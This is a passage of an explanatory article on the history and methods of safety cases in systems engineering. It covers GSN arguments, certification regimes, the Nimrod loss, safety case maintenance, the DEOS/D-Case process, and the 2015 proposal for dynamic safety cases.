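# Dynamic safety cases and their origins in systems engineering

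## What a safety case is and how certification uses it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer or operator of a hazardous system usually writes it, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into use. British oil platforms, nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft all have them. A dynamic safety case is a later variant in which engineers link parts of the argument to data from the working system and set rules for revising the argument when the data change. The idea developed in systems engineering, largely in work on aircraft and other machines that depend on software. Since 2023, AI safety researchers and developers have adopted it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

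### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the pump is adequately safe for routine use". Evidence is any record that bears on a claim, such as test results, failure calculations, inspection reports or service history. The argument is the chain of smaller claims that connects the evidence to the overall claim. Context defines a claim's terms and where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement that the claim depends on but that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Engineers use the same structure to argue that a system is secure or reliable, and all such arguments, including safety cases, are called "assurance cases".

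A safety case must include an argument for why its evidence, such as test reports, is enough. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, gives the example of a control system with two parallel lanes. The argument is that two lanes make the system safe enough, provided that they fail independently. The evidence is reliability calculations for the hardware and an analysis showing that no single fault takes out both lanes. Without the argument, a reader would not know why the fault analysis matters.

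Engineers used to write these arguments as continuous prose, which made them hard to find. Wilson and colleagues, writing in 1995, often found a convincing argument in industrial safety cases, but only after annotating and cross-referencing the text. Their group at the University of York had by then begun to develop Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that shows each part of an argument as a box and each relationship as an arrow.

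The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the notation's rules. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A circle, called a "solution", refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads link to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

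### A small argument for an aircraft that taxis itself

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the example of an aircraft that follows the runway centreline without a pilot's help. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft must keep its sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line within set bounds. If it strays too far sideways (the hazard), it may run off the side of the runway (the accident). Two possible causes of the hazard are centreline markings that the sensors cannot detect and a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line.

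Authors usually build a GSN argument from the top down. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the standard method, which Tim Kelly developed at York: state the claim, define its terms, choose a strategy, state what the strategy rests on, then write the smaller claims that carry it out. Authors repeat these steps until evidence can directly support every claim at the bottom. For the taxiing aircraft, one pass might produce the following, with hypothetical evidence.

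| Box | Kind | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (top claim) | The risk that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway while taxiing itself is acceptably low | – |
| C1 | Context | Taxiing at about 25 knots, at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway, with no crosswind | G1 |
| St1 | Strategy | Argue over each cause that could carry the aircraft too far from the centreline | G1 |
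| A1 | Assumption | Controller faults and unreadable markings are the only credible causes | St1 |
| G2 | Goal (sub-claim) | Controller faults that steer the aircraft away from the centreline are acceptably rare | St1 |
| G3 | Goal (sub-claim) | When markings are worn or hidden, the aircraft stays within its permitted offset or stops | St1 |
| Sn1 | Solution (evidence) | Fault analysis and test results for the controller | G2 |
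| Sn2 | Solution (evidence) | Results of taxi trials on runways with worn and hidden markings | G3 |

An assessor can now go through the boxes and object to each one separately. "Acceptably low" needs a number or a rule behind it, so the argument needs a second context box. In Hawkins's own example, an insulin pump, a context box ties "adequately safe" to the British test that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The taxi trials in Sn2 count only if the crews ran them under the conditions in C1. The top claim is also narrow. The argument needs separate claims for overshooting either end of the runway, which *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) also counts as an excursion, and for night, rain and crosswinds, which the aircraft in that paper must also handle.

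The worst problem is A1, which is false as it stands. According to the 2024 paper, the two causes in the argument are among many. For example, a locked brake could also drag the aircraft sideways. The author has to add sub-claims for the other causes or justify ignoring them. Until then, the top claim could be false even if both sub-claims are true and have excellent evidence.

Drawing the diagram does not close that gap. SCSC states that GSN records what an author asserts and leaves readers to decide whether to believe it. How they should decide is disputed. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the conclusion without proving it. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, John Rushby (2015), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, points out that there is no agreed method for measuring the strength of such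 an argument. He wants to confine the doubt to the bottom of the diagram. Assessors would judge whether Sn1 is good enough to treat G2 as settled, but G1 would have to follow from G2, G3 and A1 by strict logic. He calls this proposal radical and is unsure that it will work in practice. Its advantage is that authors would have to state assumptions like A1 explicitly, because G1 would not follow without them.

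### Certification by standard and certification by argument

Certification is an authority's judgement that deploying a given system in a given context poses no unacceptable risk. Rushby (2008) holds in *Runtime Certification* that every such judgement rests on claims, evidence and an argument connecting the evidence to the claims. Certification regimes differ in how much of this is written down.

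Under a standards-based regime, the developer follows a prescribed process and submits prescribed evidence. Rushby's example is DO-178B, the 1993 guidelines for aircraft software. A developer of the most critical software had to meet 66 objectives, covering such things as plans, reviews, tests and the tracing of requirements through to code. The next three levels down had 65, 57 and 28. One prescribed kind of evidence is a demanding form of test coverage called MC/DC, in which engineers show that each condition inside a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. DO-178B leaves the claims and the argument implicit, so a reader has to guess whether this evidence is meant to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the code contains no unintended functions.

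Having to guess the rationale behind the guidelines becomes a practical problem when a developer wants to use a new method. DO-178B permitted alternative methods if the applicant could give a rationale showing that the system still met its safety objectives. Rushby notes that applicants found this hard, partly because the guidelines give no explicit rationale for their own methods, so applicants had nothing to compare an alternative against. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, names an assurance case as one way to present the rationale.

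Under an argument-based regime, the developer chooses the methods and evidence and must justify those choices in writing. The certifying authority, or a third party acting for it, judges both the argument and the evidence. Tracing requirements to code suits software that people write line by line, but nobody writes a requirement for each weight in the taxiing aircraft's neural network. With a safety case, the developer can at least state what the network has to do and present whatever evidence there is that it does it.

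The older approach has worked well in aviation. By Rushby's account, up to 2015 investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly. He suggests that the committees behind the guidelines probably had a sound argument in mind and never wrote it down, but he concedes that nobody really knows why the guidelines work so well. His explanation suggests that their success has limits. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) argues that standards are effective in conservative fields, where each new system resembles the last and the standard can incorporate lessons from experience, but that they will probably do worse where innovation outpaces that process.

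Safety cases can also receive less scrutiny than a standard. Industry and regulators from both sides of the Atlantic deliberated over DO-178C for more than five years, whereas a safety case for a single system may have no readers beyond its developers and one regulator. People who set out to show that a system is safe also tend to find evidence that it is. The standard British example is the Nimrod, a military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins reads this as support for safety cases done properly, which seems fair, although supporters of a box-ticking standard would defend it in the same way. Rushby proposes a hybrid in which a wide community of experts scrutinises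 template arguments and developers adapt them to their systems.

### Where safety cases came from

The practice began in Britain, before the term "safety case" existed. Nuclear engineers started writing safety cases for reactor designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens set out a general principle for the approach, which was that the people who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and let those people choose the methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case.

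Safety cases came to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all (Barrell, 1992). Until then, inspectors had enforced the same rigid rules on every installation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the new system, which required each operator to identify the hazards on its own platform, show how it would control them, and get the authorities' approval for the result. Regulations followed in 1992, and operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995.

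Reportable accidents in the British offshore industry then fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, according to Rushby. Nobody can tell how much of that fall was due to safety cases, because other things changed too. The government had made four sets of new offshore safety regulations by March 1996, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1996), and Cullen had also wanted a single regulator for the whole sector.

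These early cases were often narratives about a plant and its management. The nuclear industry introduced the explicit argument. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown, and the engineers realised that they had no good way of fitting computers into the safety case. They therefore required an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. GSN and similar notations followed in the 1990s. Defence, rail, and parts of the car and medical device industries also adopted safety cases. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration asks for one when a manufacturer submits an infusion pump.

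### Who writes the case, who judges it, and when

The organisation that creates the risk normally writes the safety case or pays someone to write it. For an offshore platform, that organisation is the operator. In British defence, the contractor often drafts and maintains the document, but a named official on the ministry's project team owns it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, sets out who signs the report and in what order. A safety committee, including an independent auditor if the project has one, checks that the report fairly describes the current state of safety. The official with delegated responsibility then authorises the report and thereby personally accepts the risk. Where the law or military rules require it, an outside regulator must also endorse the case. The project remains responsible even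 after the regulator approves the case, in line with the Robens principle.

The ministry distinguishes the safety case, the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a particular date. Only the report is signed and goes through approval. The report may be a few pages long for low-risk equipment, while the documents behind a nuclear licence are enormous. It may also conclude that the system is not safe enough. ASEMS treats that as a legitimate result, preferably one reached before the project has spent most of its money.

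Reports are due at milestones. A large defence project typically produces them for its business case, before trials, before production and before the equipment enters service, then again for major changes and for disposal. If some evidence is still missing at a milestone, the responsible official can let the project go ahead with caveats, which are limits on use. An authority might clear the taxiing aircraft for calm days only, and somebody would have to tell the crews about this limit and make sure they followed it.

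In civil aviation, the manufacturer and the authority (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration) start talking earlier. They agree which regulations apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. The authority still makes its decision before the aircraft carries passengers. Offshore operators likewise had to submit a safety case for each installation and have it accepted before operations began, as Baily (1996) explains from inside the HSE in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Rushby observes that traditional certifiers expect the software, its surroundings and all the supporting documents to be finished at that point. The system then enters service on the assumption that their judgement will remain correct.

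## Why a safety case goes out of date after approval

When an authority approves a system, it judges one design, used in one way in one environment, based on what people know at the time. The operator can keep relying on that judgement for years only if the design, use, environment and knowledge have not changed enough to matter. This premise is the snapshot assumption. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on published work and discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers, and found that many safety cases left their assumptions implicit and treated the context as common knowledge. Readers of such a safety case cannot look up which later events would undermine its argument.

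There are many such events. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides from the University of York, Ibrahim Habli cites Rae's 2009 list of seven things that a safety argument typically depends on, all of which can and often do change. The table below applies the list to the taxiing aircraft, using hypothetical changes.

| What the argument depends on | A change after approval |
|---|---|
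| The specification of the design | Engineers replace the camera with a newer model |
| The configuration and environment in which the design will operate | The aircraft starts using an airport with different runway markings |
| The list of hazards | Crews discover that the aircraft can stop in the path of a landing aircraft |
| The claim that this list is sufficient | The same discovery suggests that the hazard analysis missed other things too |
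| The assessment of the risk from each hazard | Markings wear away twice as fast as the estimate assumed |
| The claimed effectiveness of the chosen safety measures | Worn brakes make emergency stops longer |
| The claim that the measures left out were not reasonably practicable | A second, independent position sensor becomes cheap |

The last row is easy to overlook because the claim would become false once the sensor was cheap enough, even if the aircraft and its surroundings did not change.

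### How the assumption fails

A safety case most obviously goes out of date when the system changes. Engineers correct faults, add functions and replace discontinued parts. In *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1994) describes how maintainers who do not know the designer's original concept make changes that conflict with it, and often feel they have no time to update the documentation. He calls such changes "ignorant surgery", and after enough of them nobody understands the program. He notes that even in the industry's early years, observers documented cases in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error. A safety argument that relied on two functions being independent could become false through such changes, even if each one looked minor.

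Hardware changes with age, even if nobody modifies it. In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft described them "as designed" and ignored their deterioration. A decision to keep a system in service for longer can also invalidate an assumption in its safety case. Kelly and McDermid give the example of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors, which were to operate for longer than originally intended.

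Software can also go out of date while its code stays the same, which Parnas calls "lack of movement". His first software product, built in 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994 if he could have found the right computer, but nobody would have used it because users had come to expect more. Parnas was writing about usefulness, not safety, but safety arguments have a similar weakness because they include claims about surroundings that the developer does not control. For example, the taxiing aircraft needs visible markings, but the airport decides how often to repaint them.

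People may also stop using the system the way the safety argument assumes. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will notice the buzzer and act. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by instinct and carry on, which makes the assumption false even though the equipment works. Habli gives another example, showing pages from a Boeing 757 quick reference handbook, which contains the crew's emergency checklists, next to the same pages with pilots' own annotations.

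Audits do not necessarily reveal that a safety case is out of date. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector, Major Holden, worried that auditors followed paper trails when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground. They checked the operator against its accepted safety case and seldom asked whether the case was adequate.

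A safety case can go out of date even if the system, its surroundings and its users all stay the same, because people learn more about the hazards. Its authors usually write the first version before the system has operated, so they have to predict failure rates and human behaviour. For this reason alone, Kelly and McDermid consider it "almost inevitable" that the case will need updating. New knowledge can also come from accidents involving other systems. For example, a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft on landing, deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner. Regulators then added a rule on inadvertent deployment, so an argument that had met every earlier requirement had to meet this one too.

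Practical drift is harder to notice than any of these. It is the gradual loss of safety margin as people adjust a system in use and nothing visibly goes wrong. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center explain how it could happen to the taxiing aircraft. To reduce the time aircraft spend on a large, dry runway in clear weather, operators might let the aircraft stray a little further from the centreline, or wait a little longer before disengaging the neural network. Either change violates a requirement that, according to the safety case, the system meets. But traffic moves faster and no aircraft leaves the runway, so nobody thinks of it as a violation, and somebody relaxes another limit. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is moving above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally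 riskier.

These people believe the system is as safe as it was because they see a long record without accidents, and they are not trying to get around the safety case. But when accidents are rare, such a record is weak evidence. If the target is one runway excursion per million taxi operations and the true rate has risen tenfold, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 operations will pass without an excursion.

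### Whether the Nimrod's safety case aged

In his slides on dynamic safety cases, Habli quotes the Nimrod inquiry's warning about "paper safety". The Nimrod accident is evidence for updating safety cases if the aircraft's safety case was sound when the ministry accepted it and later events made it wrong. If it was already wrong when accepted, the accident is mainly evidence for writing better safety cases.

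The dates strongly suggest that the Nimrod safety case missed existing flaws rather than going out of date. Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), attributes the loss of the aircraft to fuel that escaped into a bay beside one of the tanks and ignited on a hot air duct. The report's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies three design flaws that contributed. The manufacturers introduced them when they fitted the original duct (about 1969), an addition to it (about 1979) and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air (about 1989). Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005, according to the passage of the report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, by which time the newest flaw was about 15 years old.

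The safety case listed the fire hazard as Hazard H73. BAE Systems, which carried out the first two phases, left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including H73. The ministry's project team then classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. Army Technology reported that the head of that team told the inquest an explosion in the bay had been rated "improbable". There had also been a warning in November 2004, during work on the safety case, when part of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod. The fire happened on 2 September 2006, about 18 months after the case was finished, but the errors Haddon-Cave found had been in the case from the start.

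The aircraft had aged. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave lists seven factors behind the loss, including heavier use from the late 1990s and growing maintenance problems as the ministry kept extending the fleet's service life. But both trends were under way before the safety case was finished, so the case could have covered them.

Operating data might still have exposed the mistake. Chapter 13 of the report (UKMAMS OBA, *XV230 Chapter 13*) criticises managers between 1998 and 2006 for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures. This gives limited support to checking a safety case against experience, because somebody would have had to take H73 seriously enough to monitor it. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The engineers and crews at the fleet's base, who knew the aircraft best, had played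 no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general "languish on shelves" once written. He recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He based this recommendation on his wider survey of military practice, so it does not depend on the Nimrod fire.

### The case for approving once

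Some engineers would deny that a good safety case needs updating at all. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise this traditional view in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* before presenting an alternative. On the traditional view, a safety argument should not change often, and one that has to change after the system enters operation was invalid to begin with.

The reasoning is that an argument for approval should cover the worst credible conditions, so it still holds after any change that stays within them. If a change goes beyond them, the author left out something credible, and the authority should not have accepted the argument. On this view, the remedy is to write a better argument at the start.

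This describes the Nimrod well. It also fits assumption A1 in the taxiing example, which left out causes such as locked brakes. Adding them after an incident would correct an old error. The traditional view also has a practical advantage, since a team that expects to revise its argument later has less reason to get it right before the aircraft moves.

Parnas anticipated a similar objection to his own idea, imagining a computer scientist who replies that software is mathematics, so a program that is wrong in 100 years' time must have been wrong when it was written. He thought this was true but "not really relevant", because the owners of old software have a growing problem either way. His answer partly applies to safety. An operator whose argument has failed needs to know, whether or not the argument was ever sound. But whether it was ever sound still matters for deciding what to fix, because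 monitoring is a poor substitute for doing the hazard analysis properly before approval.

The traditional view works best when the design is fixed, engineers understand the environment well, and somebody enforces the limits on use. If the authority has cleared the taxiing aircraft for calm days only, the crew should steer on a windy day, and the safety argument still holds. Even so, regulators have long required some review after approval. Britain's 1994 railway regulations, for example, told operators to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate".

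Most safety arguments are inductive, so new evidence can weaken one even if nobody made a mistake. The traditional view overlooks this because it treats a safety argument like a mathematical proof, which is either valid for ever or was never valid. Suppose that engineers test a brake properly and estimate that it will fail once in 100,000 landings, but it fails three times as often in service. Their estimate was wrong, even though it may have been the best available. What counts as "credible" can change too, because it can only mean credible to the people making the judgement at the time. Planning for the worst conditions does not help with the last item on Rae's list, since a safety measure that was too expensive at approval can become affordable later.

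For a brake, it is fair to reply that the engineers should have allowed a margin for error, because they have a reasonable idea of how far off their estimate could be.

### Why adaptive systems are harder to approve once

Engineers find it much harder to predict which conditions will cause problems when a system learns its behaviour from data. Denney and colleagues describe a neural network for taxiing that was trained in clear and overcast weather. The anomalies they show include a runway intersection with no centreline, an obscured centreline and shadows. In one example, the network veers away from the line. A safety case author listing the worst credible conditions for taxiing would probably think of ice and worn paint. Shadows would be easier to miss, because they rarely trouble a human pilot. Missing such a condition can be a problem even if the network does not change after approval.

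Software that reconfigures itself in service creates a further difficulty, because the first two items on Rae's list, the design and its configuration, are no longer fixed at approval. An author could try to cover every configuration the software might reach, but the more possibilities the argument allows for, the worse the worst case becomes and the tighter the limits on use have to be. If the taxiing case had to allow for any output at all from the network, the authority could hardly let the aircraft move without a separate means of stopping it.

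Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some versions of dynamic assurance drop worst-case design and let the system trade safety against performance according to the situation. Denney and Pai object that such trade-offs can start practical drift. They would keep the traditional requirement that the design account for the worst credible effects, but would also use measurements from operation to check that the risk stays at the level the authority approved.

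## Through-life methods before 2015: revising arguments by hand and the DEOS process

In the 1990s, British regulations and standards required operators to revise their safety cases but gave little advice on how. Besides the 1994 railway regulations, a 1997 Ministry of Defence software standard, 00-55, called for any change in a system's deployment to be checked against the safety case's assumptions and objectives. At a conference in Toulouse in September 1999, Kelly and McDermid presented a method for making such revisions.

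### Why one change leads to others

A safety case is hard to revise because its parts depend on each other. If a component turns out to be less reliable than expected, engineers may have to correct the component analysis, then the calculation that uses it, then every claim based on that calculation. Kelly and McDermid call this a "ripple effect". They found that engineers had trouble tracing it through poorly structured documents, so the quality of an update depended largely on how well the team understood the text.

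Wilson and colleagues had seen the same problem in industry. Authors often left out the formulas behind their calculations, so when a number changed, somebody had to work out the formula again. A few key people often carried the reasons for design decisions in their heads. Wilson and colleagues thought these problems were more likely to introduce flaws during maintenance than to hide existing ones.

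Kelly and McDermid proposed using the GSN diagram to trace a change through the safety argument. An engineer can start at the box that the change contradicts and follow the arrows from there.

### Following a change through five boxes

One of their examples is a chain of five boxes for an unnamed system. The bottom box is a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and what happens when it does. A fault tree then combines these failures to estimate how likely the whole system is to fail.

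| Box | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal (top claim) | The system is acceptably safe |
| 2 | Goal | The chance of system failure is below 10 in 10,000 a year |
| 3 | Goal | The fault tree puts this chance at 1.3 in 10,000 a year |
| 4 | Goal | The components are as reliable as the fault tree assumes |
| 5 | Solution (evidence) | Failure modes and effects analysis of the components |

The method begins when somebody recognises a challenge to the safety case, meaning a fact that contradicts its requirements, evidence or context. Suppose maintenance records show a component failing three times as often as the analysis in box 5 predicted. The engineer then expresses the challenge in GSN by drawing a cross over the box it directly contradicts, in this case box 5.

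The third step is to follow the effects. Box 5 no longer supports box 4, so box 4 is in doubt, and so are boxes 3 and 2 and the top claim above them. A change to a context box spreads downward, because every claim beneath the one it is attached to inherits that context. In the taxiing example, an operator who wanted to taxi at night would have to change C1, which would put the whole argument in question. A mistake in the trial results would cast doubt on the claim about worn markings and the claims above it, but would give no reason to doubt the controller tests.

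These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They mark every box that the change could affect, and the engineer then decides which ones it does affect. In the five-box argument, the engineer can't decide this from the arrows alone. If the system fails whenever this one component fails, and no other failure matters, tripling the component's failure rate raises the estimate in box 3 to 3.9 in 10,000, which is still within the limit in box 2, so the top claim still holds. But if the system fails only when two such components fail independently in the same period, the estimate rises about ninefold, to 11.7 in 10,000, and box 2 is false. The diagram is the same in both cases, so the engineer has to go back to the fault tree.

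If the damage is real, the fourth step is to choose a recovery. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the team could weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The team can also change the design, and in this example they conclude that it needs more reliable components. Any such change is a new challenge, which the engineer must trace in the same way. A replacement component might draw more power, for instance, and invalidate evidence elsewhere in the safety case.

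The last step is to repair the argument from the top down. The engineer checks that the claims in boxes 1 and 2 are still the right ones, puts the new estimate in box 3, confirms box 4 and replaces the analysis in box 5. One change may take several rounds of damage and repair.

### What the method leaves to people

Kelly and McDermid also work through part of a safety argument for a nuclear reactor's computer-based control system, which must respond within 5 seconds when it needs to trip (shut down) the reactor. The main timing evidence is an analysis of the code, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. After approval, somebody discovers a flaw in the tool that produced the 2.7-second figure.

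The diagram quickly shows which claims this affects, but the engineer still has to choose how to respond. The test result supports the 5-second claim with time to spare, so one reasonable option is to accept a weaker argument. The engineer could also wait and deal with several changes together, replace the analysis with a different kind of evidence, or repeat it with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think repeating it is probably best. They are right not to rely too heavily on the tests, since tests may never exercise the slowest path through the code.

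To reduce how often an argument needs repair, Kelly and McDermid recommend supporting the same claim with independent kinds of evidence and including safety margins. They compare a margin to a car's crumple zone because it can absorb a change before it affects claims higher in the argument.

The engineer's judgement matters most when deciding that a change has no impact on part of the argument, because a wrong decision ends the search there and the engineer misses any effects further along. Kelly and McDermid therefore advise engineers to write down why they left a box unchanged. GSN arrows do not show every link between pieces of evidence, so the engineer also has to know, for example, that a new failure analysis changes the fault tree too.

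Their software tool, the Safety Argument Manager, prompted the engineer to consider each possible effect but could not resolve any of them itself. They found such a tool vital for all but trivially simple arguments. Even so, the practice spread slowly, if at all. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 and reported that engineers in industry still updated safety cases by hand, which was expensive and prone to error. Fifteen of the 26 approaches could find only the boxes that a change directly contradicted. The Safety Argument Manager could also trace indirect effects, but it flagged some boxes that the change had not damaged.

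A more basic limitation is that the method starts only once someone has noticed a change. Kelly and McDermid ask operators to collect data routinely, and they point to the incident reporting systems that standard 00-55 already required. But the method doesn't connect those systems to the diagram, and the diagram doesn't show how bad the data must be before someone draws a cross. Incident reports can also miss a change that has not yet caused an incident, such as the train drivers' habit of cancelling the warning buzzer.

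### The DEOS project

A group of Japanese researchers worked on the problem for software that changes continually. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) set up their project, DEOS, which was led by Mario Tokoro of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. The name originally stood for "Dependable Embedded Operating Systems" and later also for "Dependability Engineering for Open Systems".

The second name reflects a wider ambition. In a 2009 talk, *Challenge to Open Systems Dependability*, Tokoro argued that earlier dependability work had assumed closed systems. Embedded software had become so large, with so many bought-in parts, that nobody could understand all of it, while requirements and network services kept changing during operation. DEOS researchers call a system "open" if its boundaries, functions and structure change over time, whether or not its software is open source.

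The DEOS process has two connected cycles, which the DEOS Project defines in its glossary. The change accommodation cycle deals with new objectives and surroundings. Stakeholders, including users, operators, developers and certifiers, say what they need, analyse the risks and agree on requirements, and developers then build or modify the system to match. The failure response cycle deals with actual or impending failures, meaning any departure from the range of operation that the stakeholders agreed on. Software or staff act at once to prevent the failure or limit the damage, and then people look for the cause and explain it to the stakeholders.

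Both cycles use an assurance case called D-Case. The DEOS Project's *Concept of DEOS* also uses this name for the method by which stakeholders reach agreement, and recommends recording their reasoning as well as the result. One purpose is to settle responsibility in advance. Tokoro said in The Open Group's *Open Group Releases Dependability Through Assuredness™ Standard* that, with so many parts involved, it is hard to say who is accountable when a system fails.

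### Monitoring and scripted responses

Matsuno and Yamamoto (2012), in *Consensus Building and In-operation Assurance for Service Dependability*, explain how a D-Case connects to a running system. They start with GSN and add a monitoring node, a kind of evidence box that refers to live data instead of a finished report. Each monitoring node has an "in-operation range", the range of values the stakeholders have agreed to accept. They also add an external node, which links to another system's D-Case when part of the argument depends on that system.

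In one of their examples, a task might use too much of a computer's processing power. The stakeholders agree that the task should use less than 50 per cent and choose a response in case it uses more. A table links the terms in the D-Case to the corresponding software modules, so the tool can turn the agreement into a short program called a D-Script. While the system runs, a monitoring module measures the task's usage. If usage goes above 50 per cent, the script activates another module that forces it back down. Changing the task, the resource or the limit in the D-Case automatically produces new code. The system can carry out only responses that the stakeholders have agreed on and stored.

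Operators can see this happen on the diagram. In a demonstration at a 2011 trade show in Yokohama, the monitoring node for a web server and the claim it supported turned red when the server received more than 2,500 accesses a minute. The responses in progress turned yellow.

Matsuno and Yamamoto track each requirement through four states. A requirement is "elicited" when a stakeholder states it, "agreed" after negotiation, "ordinarily operated" while the running system meets it, and "deviated" when a reading leaves its range. If the scripted response works, the requirement returns to ordinary operation and the argument stays the same. If the response fails, perhaps because the surroundings have changed or the risk analysis missed something, the stakeholders must repeat the change accommodation cycle. They must also repeat it if dealing with the failure shows that a requirement was wrong.

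This was an advance on drawing crosses by hand because the argument itself included what to measure and how to respond to a bad reading. But there was little evidence that it worked. Matsuno and Yamamoto describe their operational assurance as "initial ideas", and in 2011 they had to run the demonstration on their diagram editor because the monitoring tool was still under development. A web server is also an undemanding test, since a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone.

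### From DEOS to an international standard

The DEOS researchers took their process to standards bodies. According to JST, The Open Group, an industry consortium, standardised it in 2013. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability*, on 13 June 2018. An annex to the standard includes the DEOS life cycle as one of two examples. IEC expects the text to remain stable until 2027.

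IEC 62853 groups the work into consensus building, accountability achievement, failure response and change accommodation. It calls for a dependability case (an assurance case about dependability) to show that an organisation is doing all four. It also rejects the snapshot assumption, describing the stakeholders' agreement as "always a provisional snapshot in need of continuous updating". Consensus does not have to be unanimous, but no important party may have a sustained objection on a substantial issue.

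The standard's main aim is to keep a service running through unexpected changes and failures, which is not always the same as keeping people safe. If the taxiing aircraft can no longer detect the centreline, the safe response may be to stop, even though this interrupts the service and blocks the taxiway. Safety engineers could still use the process, but they would have to ensure the agreed responses put safety first.

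### Why readings alone do not show when to revise the argument

Kelly and McDermid's method could trace a change through an argument but relied on a person to find the change. DEOS collected data continuously but made less use of the data in the argument. Cârlan and colleagues found that D-Case could handle changes in certain system settings at runtime but offered no solution for changes to hazards or requirements. D-Case also did not trace a change's indirect effects through the rest of the argument.

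*Dependability maintenance system, change accommodation cycle execution device* (Yokote, Tokoro and colleagues, 2014), a patent that also lists Matsuno and Yamamoto as inventors, came closest to an automatic rule for revision. It covers a "D value", a measure of the system's dependability based on which monitoring nodes have readings within their permitted ranges. But under the patent's claims, the system requests a revision when it detects a failure, or signs of one, and can no longer avoid shutting down, rather than when the D value is low. A revision at that point could be far too late for an aircraft or a reactor.

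Comparing each reading with a fixed range also misses evidence that builds up slowly. The brake in the earlier example fails three times as often as its tests predicted, but if a backup brake works each time, the failure response has succeeded and the system returns to ordinary operation. An investigator might notice that there are too many failures, but no monitoring node counts them or checks whether the higher rate still satisfies the claim about the brakes.

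Such a check needs a rule for computing, from accumulated data, when the argument must change. Neither Kelly and McDermid nor the DEOS researchers supplied one. Of the 26 approaches that Cârlan and colleagues reviewed, only two assessed the impact of a change quantitatively, and the papers they cite for those two date from 2015 or later. One was the dynamic safety case, which Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015 as a way to continuously feed operating data back into the argument.

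## The 2015 proposal: identify, monitor, analyse, respond

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), a four-page paper for a conference track on new ideas. They wanted to give engineers a practical way to carry out through-life assurance, which means keeping justified confidence in safety from design to retirement. In his slides on the paper, Habli describes the aim as continuously computing confidence in the safety of current operations and proactively updating the reasoning about that safety.

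Unlike DEOS, the 2015 proposal treats readings as evidence for or against a claim, so many small signs can together justify revising the argument.

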